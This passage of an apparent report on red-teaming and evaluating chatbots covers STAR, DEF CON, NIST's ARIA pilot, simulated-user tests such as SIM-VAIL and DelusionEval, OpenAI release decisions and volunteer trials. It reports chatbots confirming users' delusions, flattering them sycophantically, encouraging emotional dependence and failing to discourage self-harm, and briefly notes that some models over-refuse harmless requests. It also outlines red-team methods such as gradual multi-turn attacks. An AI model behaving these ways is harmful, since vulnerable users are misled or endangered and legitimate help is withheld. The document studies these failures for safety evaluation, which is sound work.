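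The analyst would also have to avoid counting the same effect twice. If the likelihoods come from records of working sites, they already reflect how well staff there were trained, so multiplying by STA would count the effect of training again.

Experiments in a simulator would be quicker. Researchers could keep the AI system the same, vary the operators' training and the explanations they receive, and record how often the operators respond to a leak in time. But this would give the probability of a correct response in a particular scenario, which the analyst could put straight into fᵢ without a multiplier.

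## Who does the red teaming and what they look for

Risk-assessment frameworks mostly let developers decide whether to involve anyone from outside the company, and red teaming gives them at least as much freedom. A developer that wants its red team to take account of social context has to choose who the testers are, what they examine and what counts as a failure. It can change one of these without changing the others. For example, it could recruit teenagers to red-team a companion chatbot but still count only forbidden words in the chatbot's output as failures.

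### STAR

Google DeepMind's *STAR*, short for "SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming", mainly changed who did the testing. In January 2024, 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules and 286 judged the results. Most of the 313 participants did both, though never for the same conversation. They produced 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each.

Testers who are simply told to make a model misbehave tend to repeat attacks that are familiar or easy. STAR gave them different instructions for each conversation, which a program filled in from a template. The instructions had up to five parts:

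- a rule to break, such as the ban on promoting hatred
- how hard to push the chatbot (low, medium or high)
- a use to imitate, such as looking for information
- a topic, which the tester chose
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target by race, gender or both.

Because the program combined these parts at random, the researchers could work out afterwards which combinations led to failures. The price is a large number of conversations:

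conversations needed = conversations per combination × number of races × number of genders

STAR combined four racial groups with two genders, for eight combinations. If a developer wanted a hypothetical 100 conversations for each, it would need 800, and adding five age bands would raise that to 4,000. STAR's participants worked 3,236 hours in total, or about 23 minutes per conversation. At that rate, 4,000 conversations would take more than 1,500 hours of paid work. Testers can also keep only a limited number of instructions in mind at once.

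The researchers had medical professionals and fact-checkers judge conversations in their fields, and members of a targeted group judge conversations about that group. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. If the ratings were two or more points apart, an arbitrator read both explanations and gave a third rating. Many disagreements were about fiction. One rater, for example, argued that a story about two Asian girls overcoming prejudice did not promote discrimination. The arbitrators usually found some merit on both sides, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

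To test whether matching mattered, the researchers also sent some conversations to people outside the targeted group. Members of the group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38–39%, which fits better with the figures for each rule. On hate speech, members found a violation in 50% of cases and outsiders in about 41%, a statistically significant difference. On stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

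A higher rate isn't necessarily more accurate. Members objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. A developer that wants to find as many problems as possible therefore has a reason to use judges from both groups. One that believes people are entitled to decide what insults them would give more weight to members.

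Matching attackers to the group they targeted made no clear difference. People attacking their own group broke the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for others. The study therefore supports diversity among the people who judge the answers more than among those who write the prompts. It covered only race and gender, in English, with participants living in the United States.

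STAR's exploratory analysis suggested that the chatbot stereotyped women of colour more than white men. Cruder tests would have missed this, because the chatbot was no more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about one race or one gender than another. However, the participants were testing the chatbot in isolation, against rules taken from a company's content policy. A participant who thought the policy left out an important harm could not count it as a failure.

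### How instructions shape the findings

The STAR researchers also compared samples from four collections of conversations. Two came from earlier exercises, one by Anthropic with paid crowdworkers and the other at the DEF CON hacking conference. Another consisted of real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. The researchers sorted the sampled conversations into 20 themes. The table gives six themes, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

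| Theme | Flagged by users | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Images and software | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gender and race bias | 2.1% | 25.5% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Racism | 1.7% | 16.2% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 1.0% | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

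Advice was the most common theme in the conversations users flagged, but it hardly appeared in any of the red-teaming exercises. Some users may have flagged advice that was merely unhelpful, and users can't flag harms they haven't noticed. STAR's testers could not upload files, which helps explain the zero for images and software. The gap on advice is still large, and a chatbot giving advice might mislead someone about their health or marriage even when the user has no hostile intent.

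Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much the instructions matter. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, examples and definitions of harm. They then took five real sets of instructions, written for human testers, and had a language model adapt them to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life through the manufacture of a particular poison. This gave 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers tried on five models:

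5 × 3 × 3 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attacks

Feffer and colleagues varied how the instructions described the harm while keeping the attacker, its method and its settings the same. The vaguest and the most detailed descriptions led to more successful attacks than those in between. Including examples was associated with more success, while defining the harm explicitly was associated with less. A developer could therefore make its chatbot look safer just by rewriting the instructions. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage of risks is "a design decision rather than a discovery", and that developers should publish the instructions along with the results. They used AI attackers, so human testers might respond differently to the same wording.

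### Public exercises

The best-known public exercise took place at DEF CON in August 2023, with support from the White House. Over three days, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to get harmful answers from eight models supplied by leading AI companies. Gillespie and colleagues report that the volunteers included security consultants and doctoral students, and that the organisers also made it possible for people who couldn't program, even children, to take part.

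In the sample the STAR researchers analysed, the volunteers' conversations clustered around personal data, passwords and questions about how the models were trained, which the models often refused to answer. One reason is that each volunteer had less than an hour. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), found that crowds with little time concentrated on areas where success was easy and might leave more complicated risks untested. DEF CON showed that a broad public can take part in red teaming, but it was poorly suited to finding harm that develops slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

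NIST piloted its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme in September and October 2024. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe the public part, which they ran online with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Any adult US resident could join, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tested three language models, each in three roles. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant make factual errors or propose nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

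The organisers chose a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers to test products from four developers, mostly office software, at a security conference that October. Humane Intelligence also worked with the Singapore government on an exercise covering nine countries and languages, which produced data for new benchmarks on cultural bias.

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public exercises produce meaningful results and that other countries could copy them. They argue that such exercises bring in testers who know local norms, and that they help small companies that can't afford a red team. The Singapore exercise illustrates the first benefit, because a team in California would struggle to recognise an insult in a language none of its members speaks. But several of the authors helped to run the exercises, and they don't report how often participants succeeded or how many of the failures were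 new to the developers. To show that public testing finds failures a developer's own team would miss, the organisers would need to give that team the same product for the same number of hours and compare the two lists of failures.

Some professionals doubt that amateurs add much. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people involved in red teaming and observed three public events. One interviewee, called Zhì in the paper, complained about companies hiring people "off the street" with no training in testing and then treating their results as valid. Others said that users bring knowledge of their own circumstances that specialists lack. Breaking into a system takes training, but a nurse may be better placed than a security specialist to notice that patients will misunderstand an answer. *Reality Check* suggests combining public and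 expert testers, and also studying ordinary use to see whether the weaknesses they find appear there.

### From the model to the decision to build

Even a diverse group of testers can find problems only in what the developer shows them. Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at two levels. The "micro" level is the familiar attack on the model, while the "macro" level covers a system's whole life in seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

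At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and which groups the project might harm. At the design stage, it would consider how people could come to rely on the system too much. During maintenance, it might look at whether the staff responsible for responding to the system's alerts still read them, which a test of the model can't reveal. Majumdar and colleagues point out that monitoring often produces so many false alarms that people start to ignore them, as the Therac-25's operators did with error messages.

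Their paper has no worked example, but OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 shows what a red team could do when a model is retired. The team could have asked who would be hurt by losing the model, and would probably have thought of users who were attached to it, since OpenAI already knew about emotional reliance. The company might then have given users more notice instead of having to restore the model after they complained. Attacking GPT-4o or its successor would not have revealed this harm, because it came from replacing one with the other.

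Singh and colleagues also object that public exercises let people judge a finished system but not influence one still in development. By the time a system is finished, the developer has spent its money and chosen the purpose, so testing the system's answers is of little use to people who object to that purpose. Singh and colleagues want red teams to think critically about the organisation building a system and the society that will receive it, much as military red teams questioned plans.

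Most of the practitioners interviewed preferred to test just before release, when they know what the product is for and who will use it. That knowledge helps, but late findings cost more to act on. An auditing expert referred to as David suggested that a team imagine how the product will affect people before release, and that researchers study its actual effects afterwards. A small group could do the imagining at the start of a project for far less than a full test would cost.

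It is harder to tell when a red team has finished if its target is broad. A model test ends when the testers run out of time or attacks, but people can argue indefinitely over whether a clinic needs a chatbot. Someone with the authority to cancel the project also has to listen to the red team's conclusions. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would be difficult to coordinate and that some methods from computer security may not work for AI.

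### What counts as a failure

The purpose of a red team depends partly on who runs it. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* notes that companies selling AI products may care most about false answers or banned content, while national security organisations may care mainly about large-scale harm to society. Two teams could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it had failed.

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that red teams should give priority to each product's written safety specification and to realistic threats over "abstract social biases or ethical principles". They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. They take this position partly because no single definition of harmful behaviour suits every product. A violent scene may be appropriate in a novelist's writing assistant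 but not in a maths tutor for children. With a specification, testers also know what they are trying to break and the developer knows what to fix.

Wang and colleagues call a threat realistic if attackers would actually carry it out with the access they have. Attackers can gradually get a chatbot to comply over a long conversation, so a test that sends a single message may miss the danger. But an attacker who needs thousands of attempts may be banned before succeeding. Wang and colleagues also distrust failure rates. A tester who succeeds on the first attempt and stops will report a 100% failure rate. Another 99 unsuccessful attempts would lower the rate to 1%, although the model is the same.

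Gillespie and colleagues begin by asking whose values define harm. They observe that AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but seldom explain how they decide what is harmful. Early social media platforms had the same problem, with moderators removing whatever made them feel bad. On this view, a product specification records the value judgements of whoever wrote it, usually the company.

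Wang and colleagues partly accept this. They acknowledge that a company may profit from making a product addictive even if that is unhealthy for vulnerable users. They therefore advise testers to look for harms the specification doesn't cover, and concede that assessing risks to society as a whole may require an explicit moral standard. But testers who go beyond the specification need some other idea of harm, so they have to make the judgements that the specification was supposed to settle.

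Written specifications can help red teams test for social harms, so the choice between clear specifications and a focus on social harms is less stark than the roadmap suggests. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so a red team that tested the GPT-4o update against it would have looked for the fault that OpenAI's release tests missed. STAR used written rules to test for social bias.

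The roadmap's ranking of threats is harder to defend. In its own summary of the paper, Scale AI says biased outputs matter but that greater risks come from people exploiting AI to manipulate users, leak data or commit fraud. A realistic list of threats has to include ordinary use, because bias can do harm without an attacker, as it did when a health-care model underestimated how ill Black patients were.

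In 2024, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers on attacking or testing generative AI. They found that 69 dealt only with "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, whose definition and seriousness people dispute. Only 19 dealt solely with "consentive" risks, such as leaking private information, which people agree are unacceptable. They thought this balance was wrong, partly because models trained to avoid disputed content sometimes refuse harmless requests. Testers therefore have good reason to check for excessive caution as well. But people can suffer badly from a harm even when they disagree about its definition, so disagreement alone doesn't justify giving it less attention.

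Despite these differences, both sides want to test more than the model. Wang and colleagues distinguish between the model, the product built on it, and the wider system, which includes users, staff and monitoring. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which treats AI red teaming as a branch of computer security, also argues for testing whole systems and for basing threats on evidence about real attackers. Microsoft's team reached a similar view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). For all of them, a test of a medical chatbot would have to include its instructions, data sources and users.

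A developer could combine the two approaches by asking affected people to help write the specification, then having skilled testers try to make the product violate it. Parents and teenagers might add a rule about late-night use that the company might not have proposed. The ARIA pilot shows that public testers can work with product-specific standards, such as a rule against revealing the end of a film, but NIST chose those standards without the public.

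### What practitioners do and leave out

Interviews with practitioners suggest that many red teams have a much narrower job. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports that organisations often treat red teaming as "the last pass", a final check instead of something they do throughout development. Some practitioners described pressure from company leaders, and one mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Where regulation applied, teams often tested only for the minimum it required, sometimes by checking whether a model produced words from a restricted list. The study concludes that red teams may be unable to find some of the risks users need protection from. In more encouraging cases, organisations treated harm to users as an ethical responsibility.

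Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace part of the problem to the habit, learned from computer security, of thinking of harm as something a hostile actor inflicts. That view leaves out the everyday vulnerabilities of different users. One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees disliked calling content tests "red teaming" because the term treats a company's own users as the enemy. Another said red teamers don't behave as normal users do. A red team's success rate therefore doesn't measure how often an ordinary person will encounter the same failure.

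Cost and time also limit what teams test. An interviewee called Jasmine said her team red-teamed major releases but not minor updates, because doing more would be expensive and slow down experiments. OpenAI has a similar policy, and the GPT-4o update shows the risk.

These studies can't establish how common each practice is. People who agree to an interview may be more critical than their colleagues, and many of Singh and colleagues' interviews date from 2023. Still, it is telling that separate groups of researchers heard about the same omissions, particularly the neglect of ordinary users.

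### The strain on testers

Red teamers have to imagine what a harasser, a trafficker or a terrorist might ask, and then read the answers. Gillespie and colleagues compare the work with social media content moderation, which has left some workers with post-traumatic stress disorder. Red teamers may also spend the day writing abuse themselves, rather than removing what others have written. The researchers say red teaming can also cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own values.

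Gillespie and colleagues cite a study of people who work with harmful AI content, which found that red teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar psychological difficulties, but they say there is little other empirical research on red teamers. Nobody yet knows how many red teamers are harmed, or whether a few hours of testing is nearly as risky as doing it full-time.

Employers and organisers can warn testers about the content, encourage breaks and let people refuse topics. *Reality Check* recommends putting these protections in place before anyone enrols. STAR allowed participants to rest or opt out, and paid them for their time so that they had no reason to rush. DEF CON had therapists on call, but nobody used them, which the organisers took as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may avoid a therapist because of stigma or because they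 don't realise they need one. Employees may also worry about their jobs, and confidentiality agreements have kept content moderators from speaking publicly about their working conditions.

Wider participation could make the strain worse for some people. STAR sent hateful conversations about a group to members of that group, so the people best placed to recognise an insult were also its targets. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative, especially if they are volunteers. A developer should at least pay them. It could also limit how many of these conversations each person reads, and use outsiders for cases that don't need a group member's judgement.

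Automated attackers and simulated users could spare people some of this work. But someone still has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Gillespie and colleagues fear that companies will spend less on looking after the remaining workers once most of the process is automated.

### The "security theater" criticism

"Security theater" means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. In their 2024 paper, Feffer and colleagues argue that AI red teaming comes close to this when companies and governments present it as an answer to every risk. They examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed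 the problems.

In every case, red teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and the paper doesn't claim that the practice is useless. Releasing the model may have been reasonable if the developer had reduced the risk enough. The sample also leaves out any model that a company quietly abandoned after testing, since the company would have had little reason to publish a report on it.

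*Security practices in AI development* (2025) applies the same criticism to AI companies, arguing that red teaming lets them show they are already dealing with the public's concerns. It also says that finding weaknesses that affect social groups unequally depends on who takes part. Wider participation does address the complaint that red teams overlook harms to some people, and STAR's results on hate speech modestly support this.

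Participation does much less to address the lack of consequences. DEF CON was by far the most open of the six exercises, and it didn't stop a release either. Feffer and colleagues explain that conflicting interests may keep a company's own team from ever recommending that a launch be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to block one. Adding 2,000 volunteers solves neither problem. It could even make the theatre more convincing, because a company can advertise that thousands of people tested its model without saying what it did about their findings.

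Testing affected the release of GPT-6 Astra, partly because a threshold set in advance required OpenAI to act. No comparable public threshold exists for emotional reliance or for stereotypes about women of colour, so a red team that found either would have to rely on the company to act voluntarily.

Feffer and colleagues end with questions for anyone planning an exercise. They ask what level of risk is acceptable, who will see the report, who is responsible for fixing the problems and how anyone will check that the fixes work. Volunteers could reasonably ask a company for those answers before agreeing to test its product.

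## Testing long conversations with simulated and real users

Grading a chatbot's reply to a single prompt can't show how talking to it every night for months affects someone. To test longer conversations, researchers simulate the user with a second language model, replay conversations that went badly for real people, or follow volunteers for several weeks.

### How harmless replies add up

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). A person who is afraid of contamination asks a chatbot for reassurance and gets it. The reply may be accurate and kind, and a grader would pass it. But the relief encourages the person to ask again when the fear returns, and after many such replies the chatbot has become part of the compulsion. Something similar can happen in mania, when a chatbot responds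 enthusiastically to exciting plans that leave little time for sleep.

The model's own behaviour can also change over a long conversation. A language model writes each reply in response to the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so a model that has accepted a strange idea twenty times is likely to accept it again. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a longer history using real transcripts. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies. When the researchers added another 350 earlier messages from the same conversations, the figure rose to 41.1%.

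### SIM-VAIL

Weilnhammer and colleagues built SIM-VAIL, an automated test in which a language model plays a vulnerable user. They released a preprint in February 2026, and *Nature Medicine* published a fuller version in August as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers started with five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. They paired each with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief, permission to do something risky, or closeness to the chatbot, to make 30 profiles. One describes a person with paranoid psychosis who trusts almost nobody except the AI and wants a secret alliance with it.

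Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played each of these users in conversations with nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. It had instructions to stay in character and draw the chatbot into a mistake, but not to ask directly for methods of self-harm or violence. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or sooner if the simulated user decided that the chatbot had failed. The researchers ran each pairing three times:

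5 vulnerabilities × 6 intentions × 9 chatbots × 3 runs = 810 conversations

Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation on 39 aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, 13 of them related to mental health. The main score, for "concerning behaviour", runs from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded every exchange separately, so the researchers could see when a conversation started to go wrong.

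To check the automated grades, Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 doctors, who rated 375 single exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. The correlation between a doctor's ratings and the automated ones was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The grader therefore agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, but this is a low bar because the doctors agreed so little. Only ten doctors gave a specialty, and none of them was a psychiatrist. The doctors also rated each exchange in isolation, although the study is about harm that builds up over a conversation. A psychiatrist who rated whole conversations agreed more closely with the grader, but that psychiatrist was the study's lead author. The doctors found the simulated users convincing, and called only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial.

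The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. The chatbots' scores got worse as conversations went on. Simulated users without a mental health problem received safer replies even when they wanted the same six things, which suggests the danger came from how the chatbot responded to a particular vulnerability. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

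Claude Sonnet 4.5 had by far the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. This result calls for some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users, and a separate check found that models grade their own replies leniently. The researchers therefore retested it with GPT-5 as both user and grader, and its score rose to 1.9. They treat this as confirmation that it was the safest, since 1.9 is still below 3.02. But the two scores come from different testers, and the retest would be more convincing if GPT-5 had also tested the other eight chatbots.

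The researchers also took 482 conversations, replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one, and let each conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the original version. An early mistake therefore does influence later replies, but the improvement is small, and correcting one reply would not fix most of these conversations.

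SIM-VAIL is most useful for finding out which users a chatbot handles badly and how early the trouble starts. It doesn't measure how often chatbots behave badly in normal use, because its users are trying to cause a failure. It also tests the underlying models without the memory, system prompts and filters of the consumer products. One of the senior researchers works at Microsoft AI, whose chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested.

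### Isolating the effect of a delusion

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to test whether a chatbot responds less safely to the same distress when the user is also deluded. They had Claude Opus 4.6 create 30 fictional people by recombining details from 40 reported cases, and then simulated each person with and without a delusion, such as believing that the AI was a god. Both versions began with the same small talk and moved through the same stages of distress, ending with thoughts of suicide, self-harm or harming someone else. The study produced 4,200 conversations with six models.

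The effect depended heavily on the model. In the final stage, the small open model OLMo-3-7B directed users towards help in 37.2% of its replies to users without a delusion, but in only 8.3% of its replies to deluded users. When told to assess the users' distress, all six models recognised it about equally well with and without the delusion, so OLMo's lower rate was not due to missing the distress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies and suggested help more often when the user was deluded, which shows that the failure is not inherent in chatbots.

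Aquilina and colleagues also tested ways to make the four weaker models safer. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying reduced harmful replies, but not when the user was deluded. Telling it to look for a delusion before deciding how to respond made it less likely to confirm the delusion. But this only works if the model detects the delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the messages that contained one. Comparing eight sets of instructions on people in a real crisis would be unethical.

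The researchers acknowledge that a simulated user doesn't capture the unpredictable rise and fall of real distress, or the range of cultures and ways of speaking among real users. The simulated conversations lasted 16 exchanges, far fewer than in the published cases. Most importantly, the researchers measured what the chatbots wrote, not how it affected people. They say that testing whether such replies would make someone's psychosis worse would require following real people under clinical supervision.

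Comparing instructions is also difficult because the simulated user reacts to each reply. Two conversations that start identically soon become different, so a later reply may be safer only because the user has said something less alarming. Aquilina and colleagues suggest freezing a conversation and having each version of the chatbot answer from the same point.

### Replaying real conversations

DelusionEval tests models on real transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to chatbots. The transcripts belong to the same collection as the logs of delusional conversations that Moore's team analysed earlier in the year. The researchers removed identifying details and selected 589 excerpts averaging about 19 messages. After each user message, they gave the model being tested the conversation so far and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 checked the reply for behaviours such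 as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic affection. The researchers then set the reply aside and moved on to the user's next real message.

In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the chatbot's replies in the relevant excerpts showed delusional behaviour. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the figure was 50.3%, even though GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. Much of that drop is probably a selection effect. The researchers had looked for conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt would tend to look better even with the same model. The replay also leaves out the original product's system prompt and any memory it had of other conversations.

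Comparing the new replies with one another is fairer. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o, but it discouraged harm in only 63.2% of the replies the researchers checked for this. Newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 built a personal relationship with the user in 27.0% of its replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

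GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is well above the rate of under 5% that Aquilina and colleagues found for GPT-5.5 with simulated users. The studies used different models, and DelusionEval counts a wider range of behaviour, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But real transcripts may also be harder, because they already contain many replies in which an earlier chatbot played along. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a new model might never have reached that point by itself. A company could still put a new model in that position by switching models partway through a conversation.

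A replay's main weakness is that the user can't react. If the model being tested gently questions a delusion, the next message is still the one the user sent after the old chatbot had encouraged that delusion, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have calmed the user. The transcripts also come from very few people, one of whom supplied 99 of the excerpts. In earlier checks, the automated grading method matched the majority view of human graders 77.9% of the time.

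### A warning before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI now uses simulated users when it decides whether to release a model. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave OpenAI's first published scores for emotional reliance and for users with signs of delusions or mania. Those scores were based on a model's replies to difficult examples drawn from real use. By July 2026 OpenAI had added "dynamic" tests, in which a simulated user responds to what the model says and tries to make it break the rules.

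On 6 August 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026). Each score is the share of replies that followed OpenAI's safety policies.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, simulated user | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated user | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
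| Mental health, simulated user | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Self-harm, fixed conversations | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |

In the simulated self-harm conversations, the score fell from 0.967 for the previous model to 0.901. OpenAI calls this decline statistically significant and says the other simulated results were largely comparable. The score barely changed on the test with fixed conversations, which grades only the final reply, so a company using that test alone would have missed the decline.

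A fall of 0.066 may look small, but the share of replies that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. The score counts individual replies, and a long conversation gives the model many chances to fail. If every reply had the same independent chance q of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one violation in n replies would be:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For ten replies, this gives 29% for the June model and 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The true figures are probably lower, because bad replies tend to cluster in the same conversations. Minor and dangerous breaches also count equally in the score.

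OpenAI had also tested the new model with live users and found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate why the two results differed.

There are several possible explanations. OpenAI built the simulated conversations around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so they are much harder than ordinary use. It also runs its safety tests without the safeguards that protect users of the live product. Those safeguards may have caught some of the bad replies, in which case the product had not become less safe even though the model had.

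Another possibility is that the live experiment was too small to detect the change. OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 was that about 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In an experiment with a million messages, that would be:

1,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500 messages

If the share of bad replies to those messages doubled from 1% to 2% (both figures are invented), the number of bad replies would rise from about five to ten, which could easily be chance. With 100 million messages, it would rise from 500 to 1,000, which is too large an increase to be chance. OpenAI has enough users for the larger experiment, but it doesn't say how large its own experiment was. A short experiment would also miss harm that takes months to develop.

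*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that hard tests exaggerate the danger in normal use. The researchers studied Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, and report failure rates of 0.4% to 11.3% on published tests about suicide and self-harm. They then searched 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Clinicians who reviewed the doubtful ones found no case in which a user at risk of suicide had failed to receive crisis information, and three in which a user who mentioned self-harm had not received it.

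The gap is less striking than it looks. The 11.3% is the share of all suicide questions, including harmless ones, that Ash answered directly, and it directly answered none that clinicians rated high risk. The published tests also examined the model alone, while the live product had a separate program that checked for signs of risk. Clinicians saw only conversations that an automated grader had flagged and the separate program had not, so they would have missed any case that both overlooked. Stamatis and colleagues, four of whom (out of six) work for Ash's maker, call their result a lower bound on failures.

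In August 2026, OpenAI released a model despite a warning from its own tests because live results looked good, as it had with the sycophantic update of April 2025. The later decision is easier to defend because OpenAI looked for harmful replies in live use, whereas the 2025 live results mainly showed that people liked the model. It also published the conflicting scores on release day. But it didn't say beforehand how far a score could fall before it would delay a release, or how large a live experiment had to be to outweigh a failed test. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI weighed the evidence properly or chose the result that allowed it to release the model.

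GPT-6 Astra's better results on self-harm came from a different test, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.901. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations that reveal the user's intent only when read as a whole. It also ran the test with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

### Trials with volunteers

Researchers need real users to learn how a chatbot affects people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's four-week trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers randomly assigned each of the 981 participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. All nine groups had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Participants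 answered questions about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The assigned conditions had modest, mixed effects. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. The clearest pattern was that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

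That pattern doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation but let participants choose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all helped or harmed people.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides stronger evidence of cause, though over a much shorter time. The researchers first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often, including in cases of deception or illegal behaviour. They then ran three experiments with about 2,400 participants. Some read replies to an imagined dispute in which other people had judged the user to be in the wrong. Others discussed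 a real conflict of their own with a chatbot made either sycophantic or more critical.

The sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. In the live conversations, their belief that they were right was about 25% higher than with the critical chatbot, and their willingness to make amends was about 10% lower. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Because the researchers chose which chatbot each person used, the chatbots' behaviour very probably caused these differences. This supports the suspicion that approval ratings can reward a model for giving bad advice.

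After one session, the study asked people what they would do, but someone who is still angry then may apologise a week later. The gap between the two groups might also partly reflect a benefit from the critical chatbot rather than harm from the flattering one.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a personal relationship with the user, then tested the versions in randomized trials with 3,532 people. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. This is better evidence about emotional reliance than the MIT trial because the researchers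 controlled the feature they suspected of causing it.

Even these trials are too short and too small to measure the most serious harms. People in the King's College reports had typically used a chatbot for about a year. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 981 people would include, on average, fewer than one such person in a given week, and a trial with 3,532 people would include between two and three.

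### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the main methods. A live experiment here means an A/B test by the company that runs the chatbot.

| Method | Realism | Cost and speed | Ethics | What it can show about cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
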